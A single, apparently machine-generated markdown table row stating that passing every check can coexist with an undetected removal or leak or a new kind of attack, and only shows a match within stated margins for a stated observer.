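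| Every check passes | Removal, or a leak that no test detected | A new kind of attack | A match within the stated margins, for the stated observer |
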